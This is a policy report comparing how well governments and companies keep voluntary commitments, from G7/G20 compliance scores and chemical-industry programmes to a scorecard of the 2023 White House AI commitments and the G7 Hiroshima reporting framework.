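The published averages are higher than the rates of full compliance because partial compliance counts as half. Over the longer record, Rapson and Kirton put full compliance at 62 percent for the G7 and 54 percent for the G20. Those are better base rates for forecasting whether a government will fully keep a promise. The G7's published average had been 92 percent for the previous summit and 96 percent for the one before, so a single year's average can also be misleading.

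Members' scores varied widely. In the G7, they ranged from 95 percent for the EU to 65 percent for Japan. In the G20, Brazil and the EU scored 92 percent and the United States 27 percent. Brazil hosted the Rio summit, and hosts tend to score well, perhaps because they help choose promises that suit their own plans.

The United States scored 73 percent on its Kananaskis promises, far above its score for Rio. President Biden made the Rio promises two months before he left office, and the Trump administration was in power for most of the period the analysts checked. Trump made the Kananaskis promises himself. The comparison is rough because the two summits covered different subjects, but it fits the history of Britain's aid target and America's climate pledges. A promise is less secure once the person who made it leaves, and this could also be true when a company changes its chief executive.

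Compliance also varies by subject. *G20@20 Review’s Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (Kirton, 2026) reports average scores of 81 percent for macroeconomic policy, 70 percent for climate and 60 percent for crime and corruption.

### What the scores leave out

The Toronto scores measure whether governments keep their promises, and the scoring is generous. Under the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), a government can get full marks for keeping a promise by chance, because analysts don't have to show that the summit caused the action. A member that had already ratified a treaty before promising to ratify it also gets +1, as long as it doesn't withdraw. The scores therefore can't show whether a promise had any effect. Other rules are strict. For example, a member gets −1 if analysts search thoroughly and find no evidence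 either way.

The way analysts choose commitments probably raises the average score. They prefer promises that a government can mostly carry out within a year and that leave public evidence, which excludes many of the hardest ones.

Vague wording also helps a promise score well. The Kananaskis leaders reiterated their "commitment to peace and stability in the Middle East", and six of the eight members got full marks for it. All eight got full marks for continuing to work with poorer countries on quality infrastructure. It is hard to see how an active foreign ministry could fail at that. The minerals roadmap, which would have been a document with a set of criteria, got the lowest score. But vague promises don't always score well. Rapson and Kirton's forecasting model gave several loosely worded G20 trade promises only a 30 to 40 percent chance of being kept, partly because trade promises have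 a poor record.

An older study used a much stricter method. Von Furstenberg and Daniels, in *Can You Trust G-7 Promises?*, took 209 promises from 1975 to 1989 that were specific enough to measure and compared them with economic results:

score = change achieved ÷ change promised,

with limits of 1 and −1. If a government promised to raise growth from 3 to 5 percent and growth reached 4 percent, it scored 0.5. If growth fell to 2 percent, it scored −0.5.

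The average score was 0.317, so governments delivered roughly a third of the change they had promised. Promises on inflation, which made up 84 of the 209, scored 0.22, compared with 0.67 for energy and 0.76 for trade. The Toronto formula would turn 0.317 into 66 percent, but it would also give 50 percent to a government that had changed nothing, so the two sets of scores shouldn't be put on the same scale.

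Von Furstenberg and Daniels measured how far countries achieved what they promised, so their scores are the better guide to outcome targets. The Toronto record is the closer comparison for most AI safety commitments, which promise an activity or a document.

Neither method assesses whether a promise was worth keeping. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Commentary on the report "Mapping G20 Decisions Implementation"* warned that casual readers of another set of G20 scores might assume that implementing a commitment is always desirable.

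### Deadlines, firm words and follow-up meetings

The Toronto groups have also looked for features of a promise that go with higher scores. Kirton and Rapson's *Raising compliance with G20 commitments* analysed 5,407 scores for 277 promises made between 2008 and 2018. Allowing for national income and the year, compliance was 4.4 percent higher when ministers held a meeting on the same subject and 12.3 percent higher when leaders used firm words such as "pledge" instead of weak ones such as "support". It was 15.1 percent lower when the promise contained a specific date.

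Their later study found the same pattern in more data. G20 promises had 55 percent higher odds of full compliance when a ministerial meeting was held before the summit, and 49 percent higher odds when one was held afterwards. Promises that named a date had 40 percent lower odds, and those that named a sum of money had 55 percent lower odds. If a typical G20 promise has a 54 percent chance of full compliance, these figures imply a 41 percent chance for an otherwise similar promise that names a date and a 35 percent chance for one that names a sum.

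Deadlines can accompany lower compliance without making governments do less, because a date makes failure easier to see and leaders may set dates mainly for difficult tasks. The length of the deadline also seems to matter. In *Multiple Regressions on G20 Compliance Catalysts*, Bracht and Nguyen (2018) found lower scores for promises with timetables of several years but no clear difference for one-year timetables. Kirton, Warren and Rapson (2021) found higher compliance with G20 climate promises when the deadline was six months or less. A short deadline may mean that the people who made the promise are still responsible for carrying it out, or leaders may set one only when the work is nearly finished.

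The evidence on wording is less consistent. Promises with firmer wording generally score higher on compliance, but in the same climate study, those with weaker wording scored higher. Even when firm wording and compliance do go together, governments may have chosen firm wording because they already meant to act.

Ministerial meetings are a more plausible cause of compliance, since they give officials a reason to prepare something and a chance to coordinate. Kirton and Cormier (2015) report that compliance rises when the relevant ministers meet more often and an accountability mechanism is also in place. *G20 Compliance on Commitments by Catalyst Type* (Larionova, Rakhmangulov and Shelepov, 2018) reports an average score of +0.64 for promises that included self-monitoring, compared with +0.37 for promises with a timeline, but only four of the scored promises included self-monitoring. Leaders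 seldom include it. According to the G20 Research Group, very few of the 195 commitments from the 2025 Johannesburg summit require anyone to monitor or report on implementation.

Together, these features explained only about 7 or 8 percent of the variation in scores in both studies. Rapson and Kirton's regression model predicted compliance correctly 67 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent for always predicting success for the G7. A more complex machine-learning model reached 86 to 88 percent, but that accuracy might not carry over to a new summit if the training data included other members' scores on the same promises.

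The wording of an AI safety commitment is therefore probably weak evidence of whether a company will keep it. A forecaster would learn more from the company's record and from who checks its compliance.

### Peer review by other governments

The Toronto analysts work outside government, without access to officials' files. In a peer review, other governments question the responsible officials directly, and some reviewers travel to the country to do so.

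The OECD's donor committee reviews each member's aid programme roughly every five or six years. Examiners from two other members work with OECD staff. They visit the donor's capital and usually a country that receives its aid, then publish recommendations and later check what the donor did about them.

The OECD's Working Group on Bribery monitors a binding 1997 treaty that requires governments to make bribing foreign officials a crime. Two member countries lead each review, and their examiners visit the country to meet prosecutors, companies and civil society groups. The government under review can comment on the report but can't block it. Two years later, the government must account for each recommendation, and the group publishes its judgement of whether the government has implemented each one fully, partly or not at all.

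The Universal Periodic Review, which the UN Human Rights Council began in 2008, covers every UN member about once every five years. Any government can make recommendations to any other. Reviewers rely on a report by the government under review and on summaries of UN findings and civil society submissions, without visiting the country. The government then accepts each recommendation or merely "notes" it, and nobody officially grades the results.

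| | OECD aid reviews | OECD bribery reviews | Universal Periodic Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Two other donors and OECD staff | Two other treaty parties and OECD staff | Any UN member |
| Country visit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Official check on earlier recommendations | Yes | Yes, with a published grade for each | Mostly through the government's own next report |

UPR Info, a Geneva organisation that follows the human rights reviews, estimated in 2014 that governments had at least partly acted on 48 percent of the recommendations about two and a half years after receiving them. That is a respectable rate for a process with no visits or penalties. But many recommendations are easy, governments accept vague ones more readily than specific ones, and some governments would have acted anyway. Comparing this rate with those from the OECD reviews would not be very informative, because a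 reviewer can raise the rate by asking for less.

The aid reviews show that peer review can do little when donors lack political will. Reviewers have repeatedly urged donors to move towards the 0.7 percent target, but most still miss it. The reviews may do more to improve how donors spend aid than to increase the amount.

Britain is the best-known case of the bribery reviews pressing a reluctant government. In December 2006 its Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into the arms company BAE Systems over contracts with Saudi Arabia. The working group sent examiners back to London in 2008 and published a harsh report on Britain's outdated bribery law, which it had already criticised. Parliament passed a new Bribery Act in 2010. The reviews were not the only cause, since British campaigners and legal reformers had also wanted a new law, but the group's repeated visits made it harder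 for ministers to drop the subject. Many other parties to the treaty have passed the required laws but have rarely or never punished anyone under them.

All of this is case evidence. As with the voluntary national reviews, nearly every eligible government takes part, which leaves no good comparison group.

### Rankings and blacklists

A scorecard needs no cooperation from the governments it grades. The political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons have led research on "global performance indicators", which are regular public assessments that compare countries. They argue that a grade can influence a government by embarrassing officials, giving domestic critics something to cite, or changing how investors and other governments treat the country.

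One of Kelley and Simmons's main cases is the US State Department's yearly report on human trafficking, which sorts countries into tiers. They found that governments were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, and that harsh grades also prompted action. A country in the lowest tier can lose some American aid, so governments faced financial pressure as well as embarrassment.

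*The Power of Global Performance Indicators*, an edited book, includes a study of the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking, which led many governments to change their business regulations. Like the Millennium Development Goals, the ranking also gave governments a reason to improve their scores without improving what the scores were meant to measure, and it became a target for manipulation. The World Bank ended it in 2021 after investigators found irregularities in the data for several countries, including China.

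The book also has a chapter on the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets non-binding standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. In its peer reviews, experts visit a country about once every ten years, and members discuss and publish the report. The task force can also put countries with serious gaps on a public list, commonly called the grey list if they have promised to fix the problems and the blacklist if their failings are worse. It has called for countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea, so for other countries being listed is formally just a warning.

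Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argued that the list influences governments through banks. Banks may check a listed country's payments more closely or lend elsewhere. The resulting delays and higher costs, described in a talk hosted by UCLA, give the country's government a reason to change its laws. Morse found that listing was associated with a fall of about 14 percent in cross-border bank lending, and that listed governments were more likely to criminalise terrorist financing.

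Other researchers later re-ran the lending analysis with 2,680 observations. Missing data had limited the original sample to ten countries and 656 quarterly observations. In the larger sample, the estimated fall was only about 2 percent and could easily have been chance. They found no clear harm to foreign investment or World Bank aid either. One explanation they offer is that banks already buy detailed information on individual clients, so they learn little from a list of countries.

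The Inter-American Development Bank's *Do Warnings Change Behavior* supports Morse. It used the exact dates on which the task force published its decisions and estimated that grey-listing cut inflows of bank lending and other capital by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. Countries recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss after leaving the list.

How much financial harm listing causes is therefore still disputed, but there is much more agreement that governments fear it. Officials in several countries have cited the threat of listing when pushing for reform, and listed countries have usually moved closer to the standards. Such a threat can evidently work for years because governments widely believe that listing does financial harm. It may weaken if they notice that listed countries are borrowing as easily as before.

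New laws also don't always change conduct. In field experiments, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as clients with suspicious profiles and found many banks still willing to serve them, including banks in the rich countries that lead the task force. Pressure can produce the wrong reforms. According to Just Security, an African advocacy group believes grey-listing leads to overreaction by governments, banks and donors more often than to real reform. Critics have long complained that governments use the rules to restrict charities and civil society groups.

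### Which kinds of pressure work

The evidence that public reviews change what governments do is strongest where the audience can penalize them. The task force's list and the trafficking report both had such an audience, and in both cases governments changed their laws. The voluntary reviews of the Sustainable Development Goals are just as public but have no such audience, and researchers have found little sign that they lead to major change. Publication seems necessary but not sufficient for outside pressure.

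The evidence for named recommendations and repeat visits is weaker. They let a reviewer return and ask about a particular failure, as the examiners did in London, but no study has separated their effect from the effect of the surrounding publicity. They matter most for promises about practice, which are hard to check from published documents alone.

Scorecards such as the AI Safety Index already grade leading AI developers. Those grades would work as the blacklist does only if investors, insurers, large customers or governments treated low-scoring companies differently, or if the companies at least believed that they might.

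## Voluntary environmental programmes run by companies

Corporate environmental programmes are a closer comparison for AI companies than the development goals are, because a company that spends money on a voluntary promise may lose sales to a rival that doesn't. Governments rarely lose business to each other by keeping a promise on poverty or schooling. The best-studied corporate programmes concern toxic pollution in the United States, where factories have had to report their releases each year since 1987 to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. Researchers can therefore compare companies that made a promise with companies that did not, which was nearly impossible to do with governments under the development goals.

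### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt the whole chemical industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have taken on the job of regulating their members' environmental practices only in industries the public distrusts.

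The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a programme its members ratified in 1989. Every member had to adopt it. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices on subjects such as emergency planning, plant safety and pollution. Members mostly promised to follow certain practices, and the programme set no limit on emissions. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but each company chose its own target. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

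Companies assessed their own progress each year and the chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to remove members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled anyone for this, and one board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for the lack of expulsions, because it limits how competitors can punish one another.

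### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Responsible Care had 130 of these companies as members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants. To add up different chemicals, King and Lenox calculated each plant's emissions as

E = Σ (w × e),

where e is the number of pounds of a chemical released and w is a weight for its toxicity. A pound of arsenic, for example, counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with the amount they would expect from its size and line of business.

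Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half, but non-members' progress sped up after 1990 and members' did not. Counting only attainment would miss this difference and make Responsible Care look like a success. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted outside pressure onto non-members.

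Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later dealt more directly with the selection argument, that parties who make a promise differ from those who don't, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013). They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. Because a company joins on behalf of all its plants, they could use conditions at its other plants to predict whether it would join. For instance, strict local rules in New Jersey might encourage a company to join, but they should not directly change emissions at its plant in Louisiana. This allowed them to estimate the effect of membership separately from the plant's own reasons to pollute more or less.

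They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so this is roughly four years of lost progress. The exact figure is uncertain. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used 2,735 plants and found no clear average effect in most of its models. Several others showed an increase of 7 to 9 percent, measured as air pollution per employee. The method also assumes that a company does not pass cleaner technology from one plant to another. Still, neither version found that membership cut pollution on average.

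The programme did much better on accidents than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. A different statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which is still useful. Accidents and pollution may differ because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If so, AI companies should keep promises that protect their own assets, such as securing their models against theft, more reliably than those that mainly protect other people.

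### What outside certification changed

The association announced a reform in 2002. When Lenox renewed his criticism that year, the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes and introduced third-party verification for a new security programme (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, The Duke Chronicle, 2002). *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes the wider certification system. From 2005, accredited outside auditors visited each member's headquarters and plants. All members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and then renew their certificates every three years.

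King writes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's work with helping the programme achieve its promise. Later, however, in the published version of the certification study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members and non-members among 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

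The auditors certified management systems, so a plant could pass by showing that it had a procedure for setting and reviewing pollution targets, even if its releases were high. Much of what the auditors checked was also already compulsory for everyone, because government rules covered 75 percent of the activities in Responsible Care by 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988.

Audits of management systems may work better outside Responsible Care. Vidovic and colleagues cite two studies in which plants certified under ISO 14001, an international environmental standard, cut pollution more than other plants. Responsible Care modelled its certification on ISO 14001. But companies choose whether to seek ISO 14001 certification, whereas the chemical association required audits of all its members, so the better results may partly reflect which companies volunteer.

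### The 33/50 programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 programme in 1991. The EPA asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. It invited about 7,500 companies, and 1,294 joined, including nearly two-thirds of the largest polluters. Each company could choose its own target and faced no penalty for missing it or dropping out. The main reward was good publicity.

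The country reached the 50 percent goal in 1994, a year early. EPA (1999) could measure 779 companies' pledges against the 1988 baseline, and 593 of those companies, or 76 percent, met or exceeded them. This is a useful base rate for specific, numerical promises by companies, but it falls to 46 percent if the count includes the other 515 participants, whose pledges the agency could not measure this way. The 186 companies that missed their targets had together promised a cut of 52 percent and delivered 14 percent.

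It is much less clear how much of the fall the programme caused. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors, found that of the cuts made by 1992, about 40 percent came before the programme began and 26 percent came from companies outside it. Releases of untargeted chemicals also fell by 34 percent, compared with 40 percent for the targeted ones. One of the 17 chemicals, a solvent that the United States was phasing out anyway under the Montreal Protocol, accounted for a fifth of the total reduction between 1988 and 1996. However, releases of the chemicals that did not damage the ozone layer also fell by half by 1995.

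Participants cut their releases by 64 percent between 1988 and 1995, while non-participants cut theirs by 40 percent. The EPA's totals, converted into yearly rates, show when that difference arose.

| Average yearly fall in releases | Participants | Non-participants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1990, before the programme | 10.8% | 3.6% | 7.2 points |
| 1990–1995, mostly during it | 14.6% | 8.5% | 6.1 points |

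Participants were already well ahead before anyone asked them to join, and their lead then narrowed slightly. This crude comparison gives no sign that joining made a difference. But the EPA had also written to most of the large non-participants, and some of them may have cut releases because of the letter. Both groups also had another reason to cut releases. According to GAO, the EPA had picked chemicals it was about to regulate under the Clean Air Act, and companies that made large early cuts would get more time to comply with the new rules.

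More sophisticated studies also disagree. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008) describes a 1999 study that found significant reductions and a 2007 study that argued the effect vanished after allowing for changes over time. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) examines 2,034 plants belonging to 197 participating companies. Plants that had individually signed up did not cut releases more than comparable plants that had not. This comparison would miss the effect if a company's promise led it to clean up all its plants.

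In *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Bi and Khanna included plants whose parent companies had never joined, and found that participating plants cut releases significantly faster. Their comparison can detect a company-wide effect, but it is also more easily distorted by differences between companies that join and those that don't. There is therefore much stronger evidence that companies mostly kept their pledges than that the pledges had any effect.

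### The UN Global Compact

The United Nations launched the Global Compact in 2000. Member companies endorse principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and promise to report regularly on their progress. Unlike the early Responsible Care programme, the compact expels members, but mainly for failing to report.

The UN Global Compact expelled 372 companies in the second half of 2014, according to ArentFox Schiff's *UN Global Compact Announces Its Expulsion of Business Participants*. *Which firms leave multi-stakeholder initiatives?* (Rasche, Gwozdz and colleagues, 2022) covers all 15,853 companies that were active in the compact or had left it between 2000 and 2015. About 8,000 companies were members at the end of that period, which suggests that nearly half of all companies that ever joined had left, some by choice. Smaller companies and late joiners were more likely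 to leave, so large AI developers are less likely to drop out than the overall rate implies.

Companies that reported regularly did not reliably behave better. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit criticised the Global Compact for monitoring its members too little (Common Dreams, 2011). Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, compared American members with non-members and found that members did worse on costly human rights and environmental matters, and better only on more superficial ones. Membership may still have some value, since there is evidence that members respond more often when outsiders accuse them of human rights abuses. But a company could remain a member by publishing a report each year, whatever the report showed about its conduct.

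### Why poor performers join, and what keeps them out

When the public judges an industry as a whole, each company benefits from the others' good behaviour and has a reason to leave the expense to them. A voluntary programme is supposed to solve this by showing which companies behave well. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, warns that such a programme can fail because poor performers may join to benefit from the group's reputation (adverse selection) or because members may stop making an effort once they have joined (moral hazard).

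Suppose that joining a voluntary programme is worth B to a company, through better publicity and less pressure from regulators, and that keeping the promise costs C. A company that joins and keeps its promise gains B − C. If it joins and does nothing, it gains B − qL on average, where q is the chance of being caught and L is what it loses if caught.

| | Clean company | Dirty company |
|---|---|---|
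| Cost of keeping the promise | $1m | $8m |
| Gain from joining and keeping it | $4m | −$3m |
| Gain from joining and doing nothing, with no checks | $5m | $5m |
| The same, with a 50% chance of losing $12m | −$1m | −$1m |

The clean company and the dirty one both do best by joining and doing nothing, unless the programme checks its members, in which case the clean company joins and keeps its promise and the dirty one stays out. In practice, the dirty company may gain even more than the clean one from unchecked membership, because dirty companies face more lawsuits and protests.

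King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care polluted more than their size and line of business would predict. But most had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed, and companies that joined later did not pollute noticeably more than existing members. The evidence is therefore more consistent with poor performers using their membership as cover than with poor performers joining to get that cover.

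An entry standard requires a company to qualify before it can use the group's name. The Forest Stewardship Council, for example, requires an outside audit before a forest can carry its label, whereas a chemical company could join Responsible Care by promising to improve. Audits after a company joins raise the chance of catching violations, provided they examine the conduct the public cares about. The threat of expulsion gives members more to lose if they are caught, but a trade association that expels a large member loses that company's fees and some of its influence over the company.

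A credible threat of law can strengthen all of these checks. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear plant operators inspect one another. One scholar they cite judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had few companies, and regulation limited competition between them.

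Frontier AI has few companies too, but they compete hard, so each has more to gain from neglecting safety. Outsiders would also find it harder to detect this. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care was weak only because the law made every large chemical plant report its releases in pounds, whether or not it had joined. There are no comparable yearly figures on how carefully AI companies test their models.

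## The 2023 White House AI commitments and the G7 reporting framework

In July 2023 President Biden announced that seven AI companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple joined in July 2024. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promised to:

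1. test their AI systems before release, partly with independent experts;
2. share information about managing risks with other companies, governments and researchers;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it;
4. help outsiders find and report flaws;
5. develop ways to tell users that content is AI-generated, such as watermarks;
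6. report publicly on what their systems can do, where they fall short and how people should use them;
7. give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The sixth commitment is a disclosure promise and the others are practice promises. None is a restraint promise, because no company agreed to hold back a model if its tests went badly.

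The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues. There was no monitoring, and the administration said only that it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". President Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI but took no action on the commitments.

The text also left room for argument about which models it covered. The July version applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and all others then on the market. The September version applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

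### How the scorecard worked

The most thorough check of the commitments is the scorecard by Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, between two and seven for each, using the commitments' own wording. The testing commitment, for example, became three questions: whether the company tested its models internally, whether it used outside testers, and whether the tests covered all the dangers named in the text, including whether a model could copy itself.

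Wang and colleagues made 480 judgements across 16 companies. They used only material the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. They searched by hand, then used an AI search tool to find more documents. A company got a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76 percent. Two people who each said yes about half the time would agree on about half the items by chance, so this is only moderate agreement. All four researchers then discussed the remaining items and settled on a score for each. They blamed many of the disagreements on the vague wording of the commitments.

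### The results

OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The published conference paper gives the average score as 53.3 percent in its results and 54 percent in its abstract, while the abstract on the conference website gives 52 percent.

The averages for each commitment vary much more.

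| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Testing before release | 35% |
| Help with society's problems | 35% |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% |

The top score is misleading because half the companies did not make models that produce sound or images, and Wang and colleagues gave them full marks by default. The other eight averaged about 84 percent, which is still the best result.

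The weight security average in the bottom row depends on a similar choice, which is how to score Palantir. If Palantir gets a zero, eleven companies have zeros and the average is 17 percent. The detailed tables instead give Palantir full marks by default, because it does not appear to develop frontier models, and this raises the average to 23 percent. Excluding Palantir gives 18 percent. Removing all such default points lowers the share of yes answers across the whole scorecard from 53 to about 50 percent.

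Companies earned 64 percent of the points for public reporting, compared with about 40 percent for promises about their practices, excluding the promise to mark content. In their public reporting, all 16 described what their models could do, which helps sell them, but only five reported adequate safety evaluations.

The 53 percent average also gives credit for partly kept commitments. Companies met every indicator for a commitment in only 9 of 111 cases, or 8 percent, excluding the marking of content and Palantir's default points. Three of those nine cases were for the commitment on outside reporting of flaws, which had only two indicators.

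### Amazon's score

Amazon earned 20 of the 30 points, mostly for its Nova family of models. The table shows where it gained and lost them.

| Commitment | Points | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | 1 of 3 | Described internal tests, but showed no evidence of testing for self-replication |
| Information sharing | 3 of 4 | Belonged to two industry or government groups, but showed no private sharing with government |
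| Security of model weights | 1 of 3 | Described security practices, but no programme to detect insider threats |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 1 of 2 | Included AI in an existing programme, but offered no new bounty or prize |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 of 4 | Watermarked images and video; got the audio point because Nova made no audio |
| Public reporting | 6 of 7 | Reported capabilities and safety evaluations, but not the results of adversarial tests |
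| Research on risks to society | 3 of 4 | Published safety and privacy work, but did not show that its trust and safety team had real authority or resources |
| Help with society's problems | 1 of 3 | Offered free AI courses; its services to drug developers counted as ordinary business |

The overall score is therefore

20 ÷ 30 = 67 percent.

This method gives public reporting more than twice the weight of testing, because public reporting has seven indicators and testing has three. Averaging Amazon's scores on the eight commitments instead gives 61 percent. The same change lowers the average for all 16 companies from 53 to 49 percent, because companies did well on the commitments with the most indicators.

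One of Amazon's two missing points for testing is debatable. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that Amazon used outside testers, but in their note on adversarial tests in the same table, they mention that Amazon reported external testing. One such point changes a company's score by 3.3 percentage points, so small differences between companies mean little.

### What a point is worth

A zero may just mean that a company published nothing. Only the public reporting commitment required companies to publish anything, so they could stay silent on the other seven without breaking a promise. This matters most for weight security, because describing a defence in detail can help an attacker.

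The record of chemical companies on accidents suggested that firms are more likely to keep promises that protect their own property. The score of 17 percent on protecting model weights may largely reflect secrecy, so it is poor evidence either way, even though it seems to contradict this pattern. Most companies could say more about their security, since each security indicator was met by at least one company. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that it had a programme for insider threats.

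Other parts of the method favour the companies. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, got the child-protection point for its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes child sexual exploitation harder to detect.

A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show whether a test was thorough or hurried. OpenAI got full marks for testing, based partly on documents about its o1 model. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of another model, GPT-4o, into one week. According to a whistleblower, the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. Both accounts could be true, since they concern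 different models.

The sources also conflict over whether OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders who report flaws, covers problems with its models. Wang and colleagues, citing a 2023 document, credited OpenAI with extending the programme to such problems. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies, told Transformer in 2024 that the programme excluded them. He said the wording was so loose that even a bounty that excluded many problems with models arguably complied. He thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly.

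Companies described their own conduct even more generously. Eight published material about how they were keeping the commitments, and Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with them. For example, Meta counted its public documents as information sharing, and Salesforce cited a bug bounty without saying whether the bounty covered its AI systems. The researchers were more positive about an Anthropic web page that matched each of the company's commitments to specific actions.

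None of these figures measures the effect of the commitments. OpenAI had already hired outside experts to test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before the White House announcement, and would very likely have kept testing its models without the commitments. The scorecard did not apply its 30 indicators to documents from before July 2023 or to developers that never signed. A researcher could do both to estimate an effect, but the estimate would be imperfect because companies were also publishing more about safety for other reasons, such as the prospect of regulation in Europe.

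### Why some signatories scored higher

The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 percent. The first group had only two more months to act, so the extra time is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better.

The gap is even wider between members and non-members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies had the six highest scores and averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten.

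Some of this gap is built into the scoring, because forum membership earned companies two information-sharing points. But removing those two indicators only narrows the gap from 34 points to about 30. The forum may also have helped its members directly, since its technical reports are partly meant to help companies keep voluntary commitments.

Selection is a more likely explanation for most of it. The forum's members are large developers that have safety staff and already published long technical documents about their models. Several other signatories mainly sold services or used other companies' models, so some commitments hardly applied to them. The IMF treaty raised the same selection problem.

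Forum membership is hard to separate from early signing because all six members were among the first seven signatories. The seventh, Inflection, was not a member and scored only 37 percent, much like the later group. Its score is weak evidence that signing early made little difference, because Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024.

### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

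At a 2023 summit in Hiroshima, Japan, G7 leaders began a process that produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, including assessing risks, publishing reports, securing systems and marking AI-generated content. Companies did not sign it in the way they had signed the White House commitments.

Unlike the White House, the G7 arranged for companies to report. Its ministers agreed in March 2024 to develop a way of monitoring the code, and the OECD opened a reporting framework in February 2025. The first version had 39 questions on seven themes, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). An organisation had to explain, for example, how it tests for risks, who is responsible for managing them, and how it handles incidents. Answers had no set length or format.

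The OECD publishes the answers in full but, like the UN with its voluntary national reviews, does not check whether they are true. Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025) reports that the secretariat checks only that organisations have answered every question and that their links work. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* keeps these checks and adds one that the organisation is based in an eligible country. A listing on the OECD's website does not certify that an organisation complies with the code.

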